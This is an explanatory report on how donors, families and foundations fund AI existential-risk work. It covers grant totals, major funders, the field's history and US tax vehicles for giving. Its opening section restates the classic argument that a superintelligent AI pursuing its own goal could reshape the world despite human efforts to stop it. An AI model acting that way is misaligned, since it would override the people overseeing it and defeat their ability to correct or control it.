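# How donors and families fund work on AI existential risk, and how they settle disagreements over priorities

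## What the money pays for and who gives it

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarised the classic argument for it in order to criticise it. According to that argument, engineers may build a system vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way, perhaps within 20 to 100 years. The system will probably pursue some goal, and it will be powerful enough to reshape the world to suit that goal, whatever people do to stop it. The things humans value are a tiny part of what is possible, so the goal will clash with those values unless the designers choose it with great care. Other accounts include dangers that don't require a machine with its own goal. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic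 Sector*, an academic book chapter by Campos and Schiff, lists biological weapons, cyber warfare and the manipulation of people alongside rogue AI.

Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to directly cause an event by 2100 in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. According to its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median estimate was 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments to adopt protective rules before anything on that scale could happen. These figures do not convert directly into existential risk, because humanity could recover from losing a tenth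 of its people, and could also lose control of its future without mass deaths. People also disagree about priorities. Critics cited in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* say that talk of speculative futures draws attention away from harms that AI does now, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

### Four kinds of work

AI safety funding means grants for technical research, policy, advocacy and training that aim to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. The field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), lists grants of all four kinds.

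Technical researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to find out why they sometimes do not. Timaeus, a group that studies how the inner structure of neural networks forms during training, received $1,557,000 for its running costs. Policy researchers work out what governments and companies could do about the risk; the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) received $2,995,207 in general support in February 2025. Advocates try to get such measures adopted, and Global Shield received $2,320,000 for this work. Training programmes bring new people into the field. MATS Research, which pairs candidates with experienced mentors, received $660,000 towards research expenses, and ML4Good received $140,382 to run short bootcamps.

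Some grants are hard to categorize. GovAI also received $441,613 to build up its field, which is closer to training than to research. Open Philanthropy files Global Shield's grant under AI, although it is for advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general. Two people adding up "AI safety funding" from the same list of grants can therefore reach different totals.

Grants also vary widely in size. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from the grantmaking platform Manifund, puts Coefficient Giving's grant to the technical research group Redwood Research at more than $70 million over two years. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes quick grants to individuals and new projects, had given $9.15 million in 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, an average of about $7,200 each.

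### Who gives

Households are among the smaller donors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, has had 4,872 contributors, and its *Top Contributors* lists those who gave $5,000 or more and agreed to be named. Seven entries are pairs of people giving under joint names, with lifetime totals between $6,430 and $17,110. The list also includes small foundations with family names, such as the Casey & Family Foundation, which gave $60,000.

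A family foundation can be much larger than that. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, and his sister Lisa founded the Global Technology Risk Foundation in Berlin in 2023. Lisa is its managing director, and in September 2026 Jan committed €50 million to it over three to seven years. Manifund counts four staff, including the two siblings, so the family is closely involved in every decision.

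Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a couple whose fortune comes from Facebook, started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Coefficient Giving recommends the foundation's grants. It has 217 staff, and 43 of the 119 who work on grants are on teams that deal with AI. Moskovitz and Tuna set the direction and can refuse a recommendation, but they can't realistically read every application themselves.

Donors without their own staff can give to a pooled fund and rely on its staff. Astralis Foundation, with entities in the UK and Sweden, combines money from well over a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. The Transformative AI Fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, asks the public for donations and typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000.

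The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a programme for what it calls AI resilience. Its wealth rises and falls with the value of OpenAI, whose products create some of the risk. Astralis, by contrast, refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. Outsiders cannot yet judge how much the OpenAI Foundation's stake affects its choices, because by 1 November 2026 it had not published a list of its AI resilience grants.

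### Donors, advisers and grantmakers

The donor supplies the money and decides how much control to keep. An adviser helps the donor choose. A grantmaker investigates projects and either decides which to fund or recommends them to whoever holds the money.

One organisation may do more than one of these jobs. Longview Philanthropy is an adviser that designs giving strategies for wealthy donors, but it is also a grantmaker with its own funds. The record of a single grant can also name more than one organisation. In *Future of Life Institute* (2015), Good Ventures lists a $1,186,000 grant among its own awards but credits the Open Philanthropy Project with making it. Good Ventures was the donor, and Open Philanthropy's staff had investigated the grant.

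Most of this professional help is for rich donors. According to Manifund, Longview's threshold is $1 million a year for advisory services and $100,000 for its private funds. Coefficient Giving looks for partners who give more than $250,000 a year. A household with $10,000 to donate will usually give directly to a charity, or use an open fund or a platform such as Manifund, where anyone can back a project.

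The legal container for the money matters as well, and four American terms recur:

- A donor-advised fund (DAF) is an account at a public charity. The donor gives irrevocably, takes the tax deduction at once, and later recommends grants from the account.
- A private foundation is a charity that one person or family usually funds and governs. In the US it must pay out about 5% of its assets a year.
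- A 501(c)(3) is a charity in the ordinary American sense: donors can deduct their gifts, and the law limits how much it may lobby.
- A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but donors cannot deduct what they give to it.

An advocacy group may need non-deductible donations, so a family that has put all its giving money into deductible accounts can find the group hard to support.

### Why the same donors weigh malaria against AI

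Malaria nets and AI research compete for the same budgets largely because of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use their money and careers where they will do the most good. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that met that kind of standard, at first in areas such as international aid. Donors who ask only how much good their money will do have no reason to consider only one field, and some of GiveWell's readers soon asked it to evaluate an organisation worried about superintelligent machines.

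Campos and Schiff describe the movement's habit of crediting a grant only with the difference it makes. If ten other teams are pursuing the same line of research, funding an eleventh may achieve little, since one of the others would probably have found the result anyway. Donors can ask what difference a shipment of nets or a researcher's salary would make, but the answer is far easier to check for the nets.

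Moskovitz and Tuna's giving grew out of this tradition. GiveWell and Good Ventures together created Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which makes grants in about a dozen causes, including AI safety. Coefficient also sometimes invests in for-profit companies working on AI or biosecurity. According to Manifund, Coefficient said in October 2026 that by default its shares in these companies go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures profits from companies that Coefficient's policy grants could affect.

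### The first donors, 2000 to 2016

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* names Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky as its founders. They first meant to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, a machine more capable than people at any mental task. The institute shifted its focus to the dangers of such a machine only in 2005, after staff concluded that it might do enormous harm.

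A small group of private donors kept the institute going. The investor Peter Thiel joined them between 2004 and 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and his foundation eventually gave a total of $1,627,000. Campos and Schiff call him the institute's lead donor. They report that Yudkowsky introduced him to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, the founders of DeepMind, and that Thiel became the company's first investor. DeepMind's stated mission was to build general intelligence, the kind of machine the institute was warning about.

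Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his money as a co-founder of Skype, also invested in DeepMind. Fortune (2020) traces his fear of superhuman AI to that investment. His gifts to MIRI total $1,631,447, almost exactly Thiel's figure, but Thiel's foundation is now listed as a past contributor, while Tallinn became one of the field's main funders. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) counts $51 million in grants from his donations in 2024.

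GiveWell (2010) at first told its readers that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, but promised to attend its annual summit and keep an open mind. Two years later Karnofsky explained his objections at length. He thought even an AI with a carefully designed goal would probably go wrong, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also thought the institute had neglected a safer design, a "tool" that, like a route planner, works out the best action and shows it to a person instead of carrying it out. He saw little evidence that the institute was suited to the task, and he rejected the argument that such large stakes justify donating even when the chance of success is infinitesimal.

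Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and replied that he generally agreed the complaints were either correct or not yet clearly answered in writing. Although Karnofsky had turned down the institute, he called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy and planned to keep looking into it.

Outside money arrived in 2015. That January the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new non-profit co-founded by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk attended and then gave FLI $10 million for a worldwide research programme. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, CSER (2015), explained that most of it was for technical research on AI and the rest for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. FLI invited proposals for the first $6 million and heard from nearly 300 applicants.

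According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), an Open Philanthropy officer read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser and later the head of the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. Open Philanthropy's representatives attended the panel's final meeting and settled on a grant of $1,186,000, enough for FLI to fund every proposal the panel had rated strongest. Thirty-seven projects received grants.

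This is a good example of marginal value, the good done by the next dollar rather than the average dollar. Musk's $6 million would already have covered the panel's favourites, so Open Philanthropy had to judge the proposals just below them. Its staff thought these were very unlikely to get money from FLI without the grant, but that some were fairly likely to find it elsewhere. If, for example, half of the added work would have gone ahead anyway, the $1,186,000 would have bought $593,000 worth of new research, plus whatever it was worth to academics to see the field's first open competition go well.

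Open Philanthropy's grant also made it possible for FLI to fund short projects and still spend its full budget. Musk's gift required FLI to pay out $2 million in each of three years. A one-year project uses money only in the first year, so under that condition FLI could not spend the full budget if it accepted any short projects. Open Philanthropy's grant had no such condition, so it could cover the shortfall.

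In 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would make the cause a major priority because he considered it important, neglected and reasonably tractable. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million in the field, according to Campos and Schiff. Karnofsky had once criticised MIRI, but Open Philanthropy is now one of its largest donors, having given it $15.9 million.

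### A culture close to its donors

Campos and Schiff think the field's history explains much about how it gives money away. Its first members were transhumanists, who looked forward to technology changing human nature. The rationalists, a community around Yudkowsky's writings and the blog LessWrong that prizes uncomfortable truths and numerical reasoning, grew out of this group. Effective altruists joined in the 2010s and brought large donors with them. Researchers, funders and the founders of AI companies read the same blogs and often knew one another, which Campos and Schiff compare to environmental activists and oil executives being close friends.

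GiveWell published a frank list of its staff's connections with the applicants in the 2015 competition. Muehlhauser had by then left MIRI for a job at GiveWell, and MIRI, now led by Nate Soares, had submitted two proposals. Soares shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts. Another analyst, who took part in the decision, was a trustee of another applicant and had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where five applicants had also worked or held research posts. Musk was an adviser to CSER, which shared a £1 million grant with the Oxford institute from the money he and Open Philanthropy had provided.

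None of this proves that the wrong projects won. GiveWell's staff could read all the proposals and the panel's written reports, and they openly criticised FLI for implying that there were more very strong proposals than the staff found. Karnofsky's 2012 refusal also counts against the idea that people in this circle simply funded their friends. Still, the staff who knew the applicants best were among those judging the field, and a donor outside the circle had few independent people to ask.

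Campos and Schiff have two practical worries about this closeness. Funders with friends in the AI companies may hesitate to support work that those companies would see as hostile. A field that depends on a few fortunes is also vulnerable if one is lost, as happened when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried lost his in 2022. MIRI still lists his trading firm, Alameda Research, as a past contributor of $132,226.

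## How much has gone to AI risk, global poverty and politics

No official body collects figures on AI safety funding, and funders publish on different schedules and disagree about what counts as AI safety. The best place to start is Manifund's bulletin. In the 1 November 2026 edition, the entries for 13 funders add up to about $566 million in grants for 2025 and about $1.85 billion in expected grants for 2026. More than half the money in both years comes through Coefficient Giving, which has also set aside $1 billion in 2026 for global health charities.

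### From $1.75 million to over a billion

The earliest careful count is the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). It puts AI safety spending at $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. Its 2017 figure of $10.5 million is a forecast, described in the paper as a very loose guess. Later writers sometimes give about $9 million for that year.

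This count covers the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. It includes money when a project spends it, not when a funder promises it. It also includes safety researchers at companies such as Google DeepMind, at an assumed cost of $300,000 each. As a result, the total rose whenever a researcher left a non-profit for a company, even if the research stayed the same, and several prominent people made that move in 2016. The count excludes academics working on related problems, such as proving that software behaves as specified, and anyone working on near-term AI policy.

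Estimates for the following years mostly rely on lists of grants. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists gave about $40 million in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated $10 million to $50 million for 2020. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation, added perhaps $32 million before it collapsed. For 2023, public grants come to about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that universities normally contribute about $1 million a year of their own money, and that a US National Science Foundation programme added another $10 million in 2023.

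According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and by September 2026 was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. The 2025 figure exceeds Campos and Schiff's total for all of Open Philanthropy's grants in the field up to 2023. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million.

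The early and late figures measure different things. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated what the field spent in a year, including spending inside companies. Coefficient's figures are for money it has promised, some of which it will pay over several years. For example, a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI, runs for three years. Even if organisations spend only a third of the expected $1.85 billion within the year, they will spend about $617 million, almost sixty times the forecast for 2017.

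Definitions can matter as much for a single funder in a single year. An update to the LessWrong overview estimates that Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million to AI safety in 2024, while Coefficient's own figure for that year is $168 million. The lower estimate covers only published grants that an outsider classified as safety research. Coefficient's figure draws on its full records and includes training programmes and computer security. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a third number, $46 million, for technical safety research alone. A donor who compares a narrow figure for one year with a broad figure for the next will overstate the growth in funding.

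### The main funders in 2025 and 2026

The table below includes several funders not mentioned earlier. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit that also supports animal welfare. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps. Lightcone Commons, launched in July 2026, has part-time evaluators advise a group of donors. Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. All the amounts come from Manifund, and the last column gives the basis for each 2026 figure.

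| Funder | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Its own forecast of commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit of its plan for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not available | $100M | Target; over $60M raised by August |
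| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Results of its main grant round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected total of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15M | $40M | Private information given to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Projection from grants up to 1 November |
| Global Technology Risk Foundation | Not available | About $10M | €50M spread over three to seven years |
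| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Projection from grants up to 1 November |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Money left over from its predecessor |

Coefficient's share of the total falls from about 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, although its own giving more than doubles. The drop is mostly due to the OpenAI Foundation and Longview, whose entries are among the least certain. When Manifund published the bulletin's first edition, its compiler remarked that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. Public alarm about AI had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

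The 2026 total includes some money twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025 for three years of general support, and some of that may reappear among BlueDot's own grants. The Tactical Opportunities Fund has sent $2.77 million through Manifund's platform this year, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round. Even if Coefficient's money funded all of BlueDot's grants, these three overlaps would come to about $16 million, less than 1% of the total. Manifund doubts that double counting changes the overall picture.

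Unpublished grants are a larger problem. On 1 November 2026, Coefficient's public database listed about $287 million in 2026 grants from its two relevant funds, less than Coefficient says it committed in August alone. Three of the missing grants total at least $240 million: $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. The database's totals for past years can also change. In the second half of September, the 2025 total for one of the funds dropped from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

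Donors' plans can differ from what they pay, and plans in this field have been both too low and too high. In March 2026 Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in his letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year; six months later the organisation expected it to almost triple. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14 million to $28 million, but its evaluators recommended $63 million. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that the money ever arrived, and the announcement is no longer on the Navigation Fund's website.

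The table also leaves out many smaller funders. The Future of Life Institute made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports just over $1 million from its fund for catastrophic risks. Older family foundations also give a little. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 over two years for meetings where scientists from different countries discuss AI risk. The table also omits government programmes and the AI companies' safety teams. If the companies' own researchers do valuable safety work, the field is better funded than the table suggests.

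### Checking a single organisation

A total for the whole field is of limited use to a couple considering a $10,000 gift to Redwood Research. They could begin with Manifund's *Trace*, a free database that by November 2026 held more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders, worth $3.5 billion. It combines funders' published lists with American tax filings, and users can look up everything an organisation has received. Manifund warns that software assigned most of the cause labels and that some funders' totals are guesses. Individual grants account for only 9% of the $47 million it attributes to the Tactical Opportunities Fund over the years.

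Next, the couple could look at the largest funders' own databases. Coefficient's omits its two-year grant to Redwood, which they would learn of only from the September post. If they stopped at the database, they would underestimate Redwood's income by about $35 million a year, 3,500 times their gift. Finally, they could ask the organisation how much it has raised for the next two years, and what it would do with another $10,000 that it could not do otherwise.

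Recent figures need the most care, because funders often publish grants months after making them. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025) estimated effective altruist giving for 2025 before the year was over. GiveWell's records looked complete to the end of June, so Jacco doubled the half-year total. A reader pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million that year, $155 million more than Jacco's estimate. Another reader thought that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Jacco added better data and withdrew his first conclusion, that giving had been falling steadily since 2022. GiveWell's eventual total was $418 million, more than twice his first estimate.

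Donors cannot judge from past grants alone, however complete the record, whether a group needs more money. Coefficient's staff say that the field is short of people to investigate grants. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the new hire this money would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this puzzling. He named five organisations that he thought could make good use of another $10 million, including METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and the training programme MATS. It is unclear why such well-known organisations were still short of money if it was available.

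Muehlhauser replied with several possible reasons, and they have quite different implications for a small donor:

- An organisation may want to depend less on Coefficient. Money from anyone else is scarcer, so a household's gift is worth more to it than the same sum from Coefficient.
- It may be waiting for Coefficient's staff to find time for a renewal. A gift could then cover some of the wait.
- It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and Coefficient cannot reopen every case every few months.
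- Coefficient may think the extra work would do some good, but less per dollar than its other options. The donor then has to decide whether to trust that judgement.
- The gap may already be closed by a large grant that few people have heard about.

The commenter's examples suggest that money isn't simply plentiful. Muehlhauser's answer shows why a visible gap is weak evidence on its own. A short email to the organisation will often settle which of these explanations applies.

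### How Moskovitz and Tuna divide their giving

Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. Its public records list $409 million in grants from the two funds that cover AI and other catastrophic risks: $324 million from the AI fund and $85 million from a general fund for catastrophic risks. More than $200 million of the billion came from donors other than Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, so the two funds' share of the total, about 41%, may not match their share of the couple's own giving.

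The couple put roughly 26% to 51% of their giving into AI and other catastrophic risks, assuming that total giving was exactly $1 billion and that other donors supplied exactly $200 million of it, leaving $800 million from the couple. The high figure assumes that other donors paid for none of the $409 million that went to these risks. The low figure assumes that the other donors' entire $200 million went there, so the couple gave $209 million. Unpublished grants would raise both percentages.

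According to Coefficient's September post, its first billion for 2026 is for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. The post lists biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far that year. Manifund's table likewise treats the whole billion as AI safety money, although its profile describes it as money for catastrophic risks, which would include engineered pandemics. Muehlhauser's forecast in May was also for AI alone, with about $1 billion from Good Ventures and more from other donors Coefficient advises.

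The second billion is for global health. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving promised $175 million for 2026 to charities that GiveWell recommends, and in July 2026 it raised that to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). That nearly equals everything Coefficient had previously committed to GiveWell's recommendations over a decade. Recent grants under this arrangement include $6.1 million for vaccination teams in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and $10.2 million to add iron to wheat flour in India. Coefficient describes the increase as a one-off surge, so the figure is a poor guide to its giving in 2027.

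The couple's money has grown along with their giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) said that Good Ventures' available assets had risen by roughly 50% since the end of 2023. AI funding has also grown relative to funding for global poverty. GiveWell, which has many other donors, directed $397 million in 2024 and $418 million in 2025. Coefficient's AI commitments were equal to 42% of GiveWell's total in 2024 and 84% in 2025. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expects its total grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, which would make funding for the two causes about equal. Since Coefficient's allocation alone is $1 billion and other donors add to it, some of the money may reach charities after the end of the year.

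The Next Web (2026) reports Berger's figure for the year as $2 billion, about half of it for GiveWell's charities. That looks low, because the billions for AI and GiveWell and the $150 million for biosecurity already add up to more. That total excludes farm animals, housing policy and the rest of Coefficient's health work, which is also expanding, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026). Berger may have been rounding, or counting what Coefficient will pay out in 2026 rather than what it will promise.

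Some of Moskovitz's AI money doesn't pass through Coefficient's grantmaking. He provided $29.03 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and the tentative list of funders for Lightcone Commons included about $5 million from him. The table lists both sums under other names.

These totals exclude money for election campaigns. American law bars private foundations and other 501(c)(3) charities from supporting candidates, so the couple make such gifts personally. In September 2016 Moskovitz announced that he and Tuna would give $20 million to help Democrats in that year's elections. The Centre for Effective Altruism put total spending on AI safety that year at $6.56 million, about a third as much.

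An announced political donation, like an announced philanthropic gift, may not have been paid. Anyone can check what a donor actually gave, in 2016 or since, in Federal Election Commission records, which list contributions above $200 by name and two-year election cycle. Spouses are listed separately, so finding a couple's total means searching for both names and adding the amounts. That total may still be too low, because 501(c)(4) groups can spend money on elections, usually without naming their donors.

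### Donors with a different mix

Jaan Tallinn's giving is much more concentrated. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025. According to an outside count based on each organisation's website, at least $28.2 million went to groups working mainly or only on AI, or $30.6 million if every group that does some AI work is included. The midpoint of these two figures is about 86% of the total. Biosecurity received roughly 7%, and the rest went to other subjects, including forecasting, fertility and mathematics. Global poverty was not among the categories.

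The fund's total almost doubled in 2026 because Moskovitz joined as a second funder. Tallinn contributed $34.10 million to the main round, nearly the same as all of the previous year's grants.

The gap between announcements and payments is especially wide at the OpenAI Foundation. Manifund cites a report in Inside Philanthropy that by late September 2026 the foundation had announced seven commitments worth $815 million across all its programmes and approved more than $750 million in grant agreements. It had paid out nearly $200 million, about a quarter of what it had announced. The foundation counts approved agreements, rather than cash paid out, towards its goal of $1 billion within a year.

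AI resilience is one of the foundation's programmes, alongside medical research and support for civil society. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. Manifund expects $250 million by the end of the year, but outsiders can't check either number. The programme also covers the effects of AI on young people, which has little to do with human extinction, so even a published list of grants would need sorting to show how much the foundation gives to reduce existential risk.

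Ordinary donors in effective altruism have given only a small share of their donations to AI safety. Members of Giving What We Can, who pledge at least 10% of their lifetime income to charity, gave $22.7 million in 2021. About a tenth of that went to charities concerned with the long-term future of humanity, including probably around $1 million, or 4% of the total, for AI safety. These figures predate ChatGPT, and the proportion may well have risen since. Still, they suggest that a movement's largest donors can have very different priorities from its members, so a household cannot tell from the big grants what people like itself support.

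### Compared with all charitable giving

These sums are small compared with total charitable giving. Giving USA, the standard annual estimate, put American giving at about $592 billion in 2024. The $1.85 billion that Manifund's funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026 is about 0.3% of that, and some of it comes from outside the United States. A single large foundation can outspend the AI safety field. The Gates Foundation awarded $4.5 billion in grants in 2025, down from $5.4 billion in 2024, according to Devex's *The top grantees of the Gates Foundation in 2025*.

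Global health is a far larger field. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, estimated that governments, foundations and other donors would provide about $39 billion in health aid to poorer countries in 2025, about a fifth less than the year before. Coefficient's $1 billion for GiveWell's charities is roughly 2.6% of that and would replace only a small part of the lost aid. The same sum makes up more than half of expected giving to AI safety, where a change of mind by one couple would affect almost every organisation.

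## Choosing where to hold the money and when to give it

Before choosing a grant, a family has to decide who will own the money until a charity spends it and how soon that should happen. The two decisions are linked because some arrangements bring tax relief years before a charity receives anything. This section covers US federal rules for 2026 and leaves out state taxes.

### Four ways to hold the money

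| | Direct gift | Donor-advised fund | Private foundation | Limited liability company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax relief | In the year of the gift | When money enters the account | When money enters the foundation, with lower limits | Only when the company gives to charity |
| Payout duty | None | None | About 5% of assets a year | None |
| Disclosure | Donor can stay anonymous | Sponsor publishes its grants, but not whose account paid | Public tax return shows donors, grants and assets | None |
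| Legal control | The charity | The sponsoring charity | A board, usually family | The owners |
| What it may fund | The charity's own work | In practice, almost only 501(c)(3) charities | Charities; individuals and other groups with extra paperwork; no candidates or lobbying | Anything legal |

A limited liability company (LLC) is an ordinary private company. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose this form for their Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in 2015. An LLC can buy shares in a start-up, pay for lobbying and give to charity from the same funds. Its owners can also take the money back, so putting $10 million into an LLC doesn't commit them to giving it away.

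A foundation gives a family nearly as much say, but the family can't take the money back. The foundation also needs a board and annual accounts, pays a 1.39% tax on its investment income, and faces strict limits on dealings with family members. A donor-advised fund avoids nearly all of this work, because the sponsor handles the accounts, accepts the donated shares and sends out the grants.

The last row of the table matters more in AI safety than in global health, because many applicants are individual researchers or groups too new to have charitable status. DAF sponsors rarely fund these applicants directly, but a family with a DAF can recommend a grant to a pooled fund that does.

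### What changed in 2026

Congress changed the charitable deduction from the start of 2026. Donors who itemise (list their deductions instead of taking the flat standard amount) can now deduct only the part of their gifts above 0.5% of their income. In the top bracket, where the tax rate is 37%, each dollar deducted now saves at most 35 cents. Donors who take the standard deduction can now also deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts, or $2,000 for a married couple, but gifts to a DAF or a family foundation don't count.

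A couple with an income of $300,000 and no other itemized deductions plans to give $10,000 a year for five years. If they give each year, they can deduct $2,000 a year on top of the standard deduction, or $10,000 in total. If they instead put all $50,000 into a donor-advised fund in the first year, they can deduct $48,500, which is $16,300 more than the standard $32,200. That is $6,300 more in extra deductions than they would get by giving annually, and it saves them about $1,500 in tax at their 24% rate. They would save the same amount by giving the whole $50,000 directly to charities in one year, so tax is a weak reason for a household like this to choose one way of holding the money over another.

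### A million dollars in shares

Tax matters far more when the gift is an investment that has risen in value. Suppose a couple with an income of $5 million owns listed shares worth $1 million, bought years ago for $100,000. If they sold the shares, they would owe 23.8% of the $900,000 gain, or $214,200, so by giving the shares away they forgo the $785,800 they would have had left to spend.

If they give the shares to a charity instead, nobody pays tax on the gain. They can't deduct the first $25,000 of the gift, which is 0.5% of their income, so they deduct $975,000 and save 35% of that, or $341,250, in tax. The net cost of the gift is $785,800 minus $341,250, or $444,550.

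| Route | Recipient gets | Income tax saved | Real cost to the couple | Cost per dollar received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares to a charity | $1,000,000 | $341,250 | $444,550 | $0.44 |
| Shares to a DAF | $1,000,000 | $341,250 | $444,550 | $0.44 |
| Shares to their own foundation, which sells them | $987,490 | $341,250 | $444,550 | $0.45 |
| Shares to their own LLC | Nothing yet | $0 | Nothing yet | – |
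| Shares to a 501(c)(4) | $1,000,000 | $0 | $785,800 | $0.79 |
| Shares sold, cash to a 501(c)(4) | $785,800 | $0 | $785,800 | $1.00 |

A dollar that reaches an advocacy group after a sale costs the couple 2.25 times as much as a dollar that reaches a charity, so the group has to do at least 2.25 times as much good with each dollar to justify the choice. Much of the gap comes from the tax the couple pays on the gain when they sell the shares themselves. A 501(c)(4) that accepts shares can normally sell them without paying that tax, although it may owe some if it also spends money on elections. Before selling any shares, a donor should therefore ask whether the group can accept them.

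The foundation looks almost as good as the DAF here only because the couple's income is so high and the shares are listed. Each year, donors can deduct gifts of shares worth up to 30% of their income if they give to a charity or DAF, but only up to 20% if they give to their own foundation. On an income of $3 million, the couple could deduct at most $900,000 of a DAF gift or $600,000 of a foundation gift in the first year, and would have up to five more years to deduct the rest.

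If the couple gave shares in a company that is not yet listed to their own foundation, they could deduct only the original $100,000. After the 0.5% floor, this would save them $26,250 instead of $341,250. A DAF gift keeps the full deduction, provided an independent appraiser values the shares. This makes a DAF attractive to the staff of a private AI company who want to give before it goes public.

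### Does money sit idle in donor-advised funds?

The main objection to donor-advised funds is that no law sets a deadline for the money to reach a working charity after the donor takes the tax deduction. In principle it can stay in the account for generations.

The Donor Advised Fund Research Collaborative's *The Annual DAF Report 2025* (2025) provides the standard figures on donor-advised funds, drawn from sponsors' tax returns for the 2024 financial year. According to TaxProf Blog, Americans had 3.56 million accounts holding $326.45 billion, an average of $91,611 each. Sponsors granted $64.89 billion during the year, about $25 billion less than the $89.64 billion donors put in. Total assets rose by roughly $70 billion, mostly because of investment gains.

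Critics also dispute what counts as a grant. Some money moves from one DAF sponsor to another, which brings it no closer to a charity that will use it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donor advised funds* puts these transfers at billions of dollars a year.

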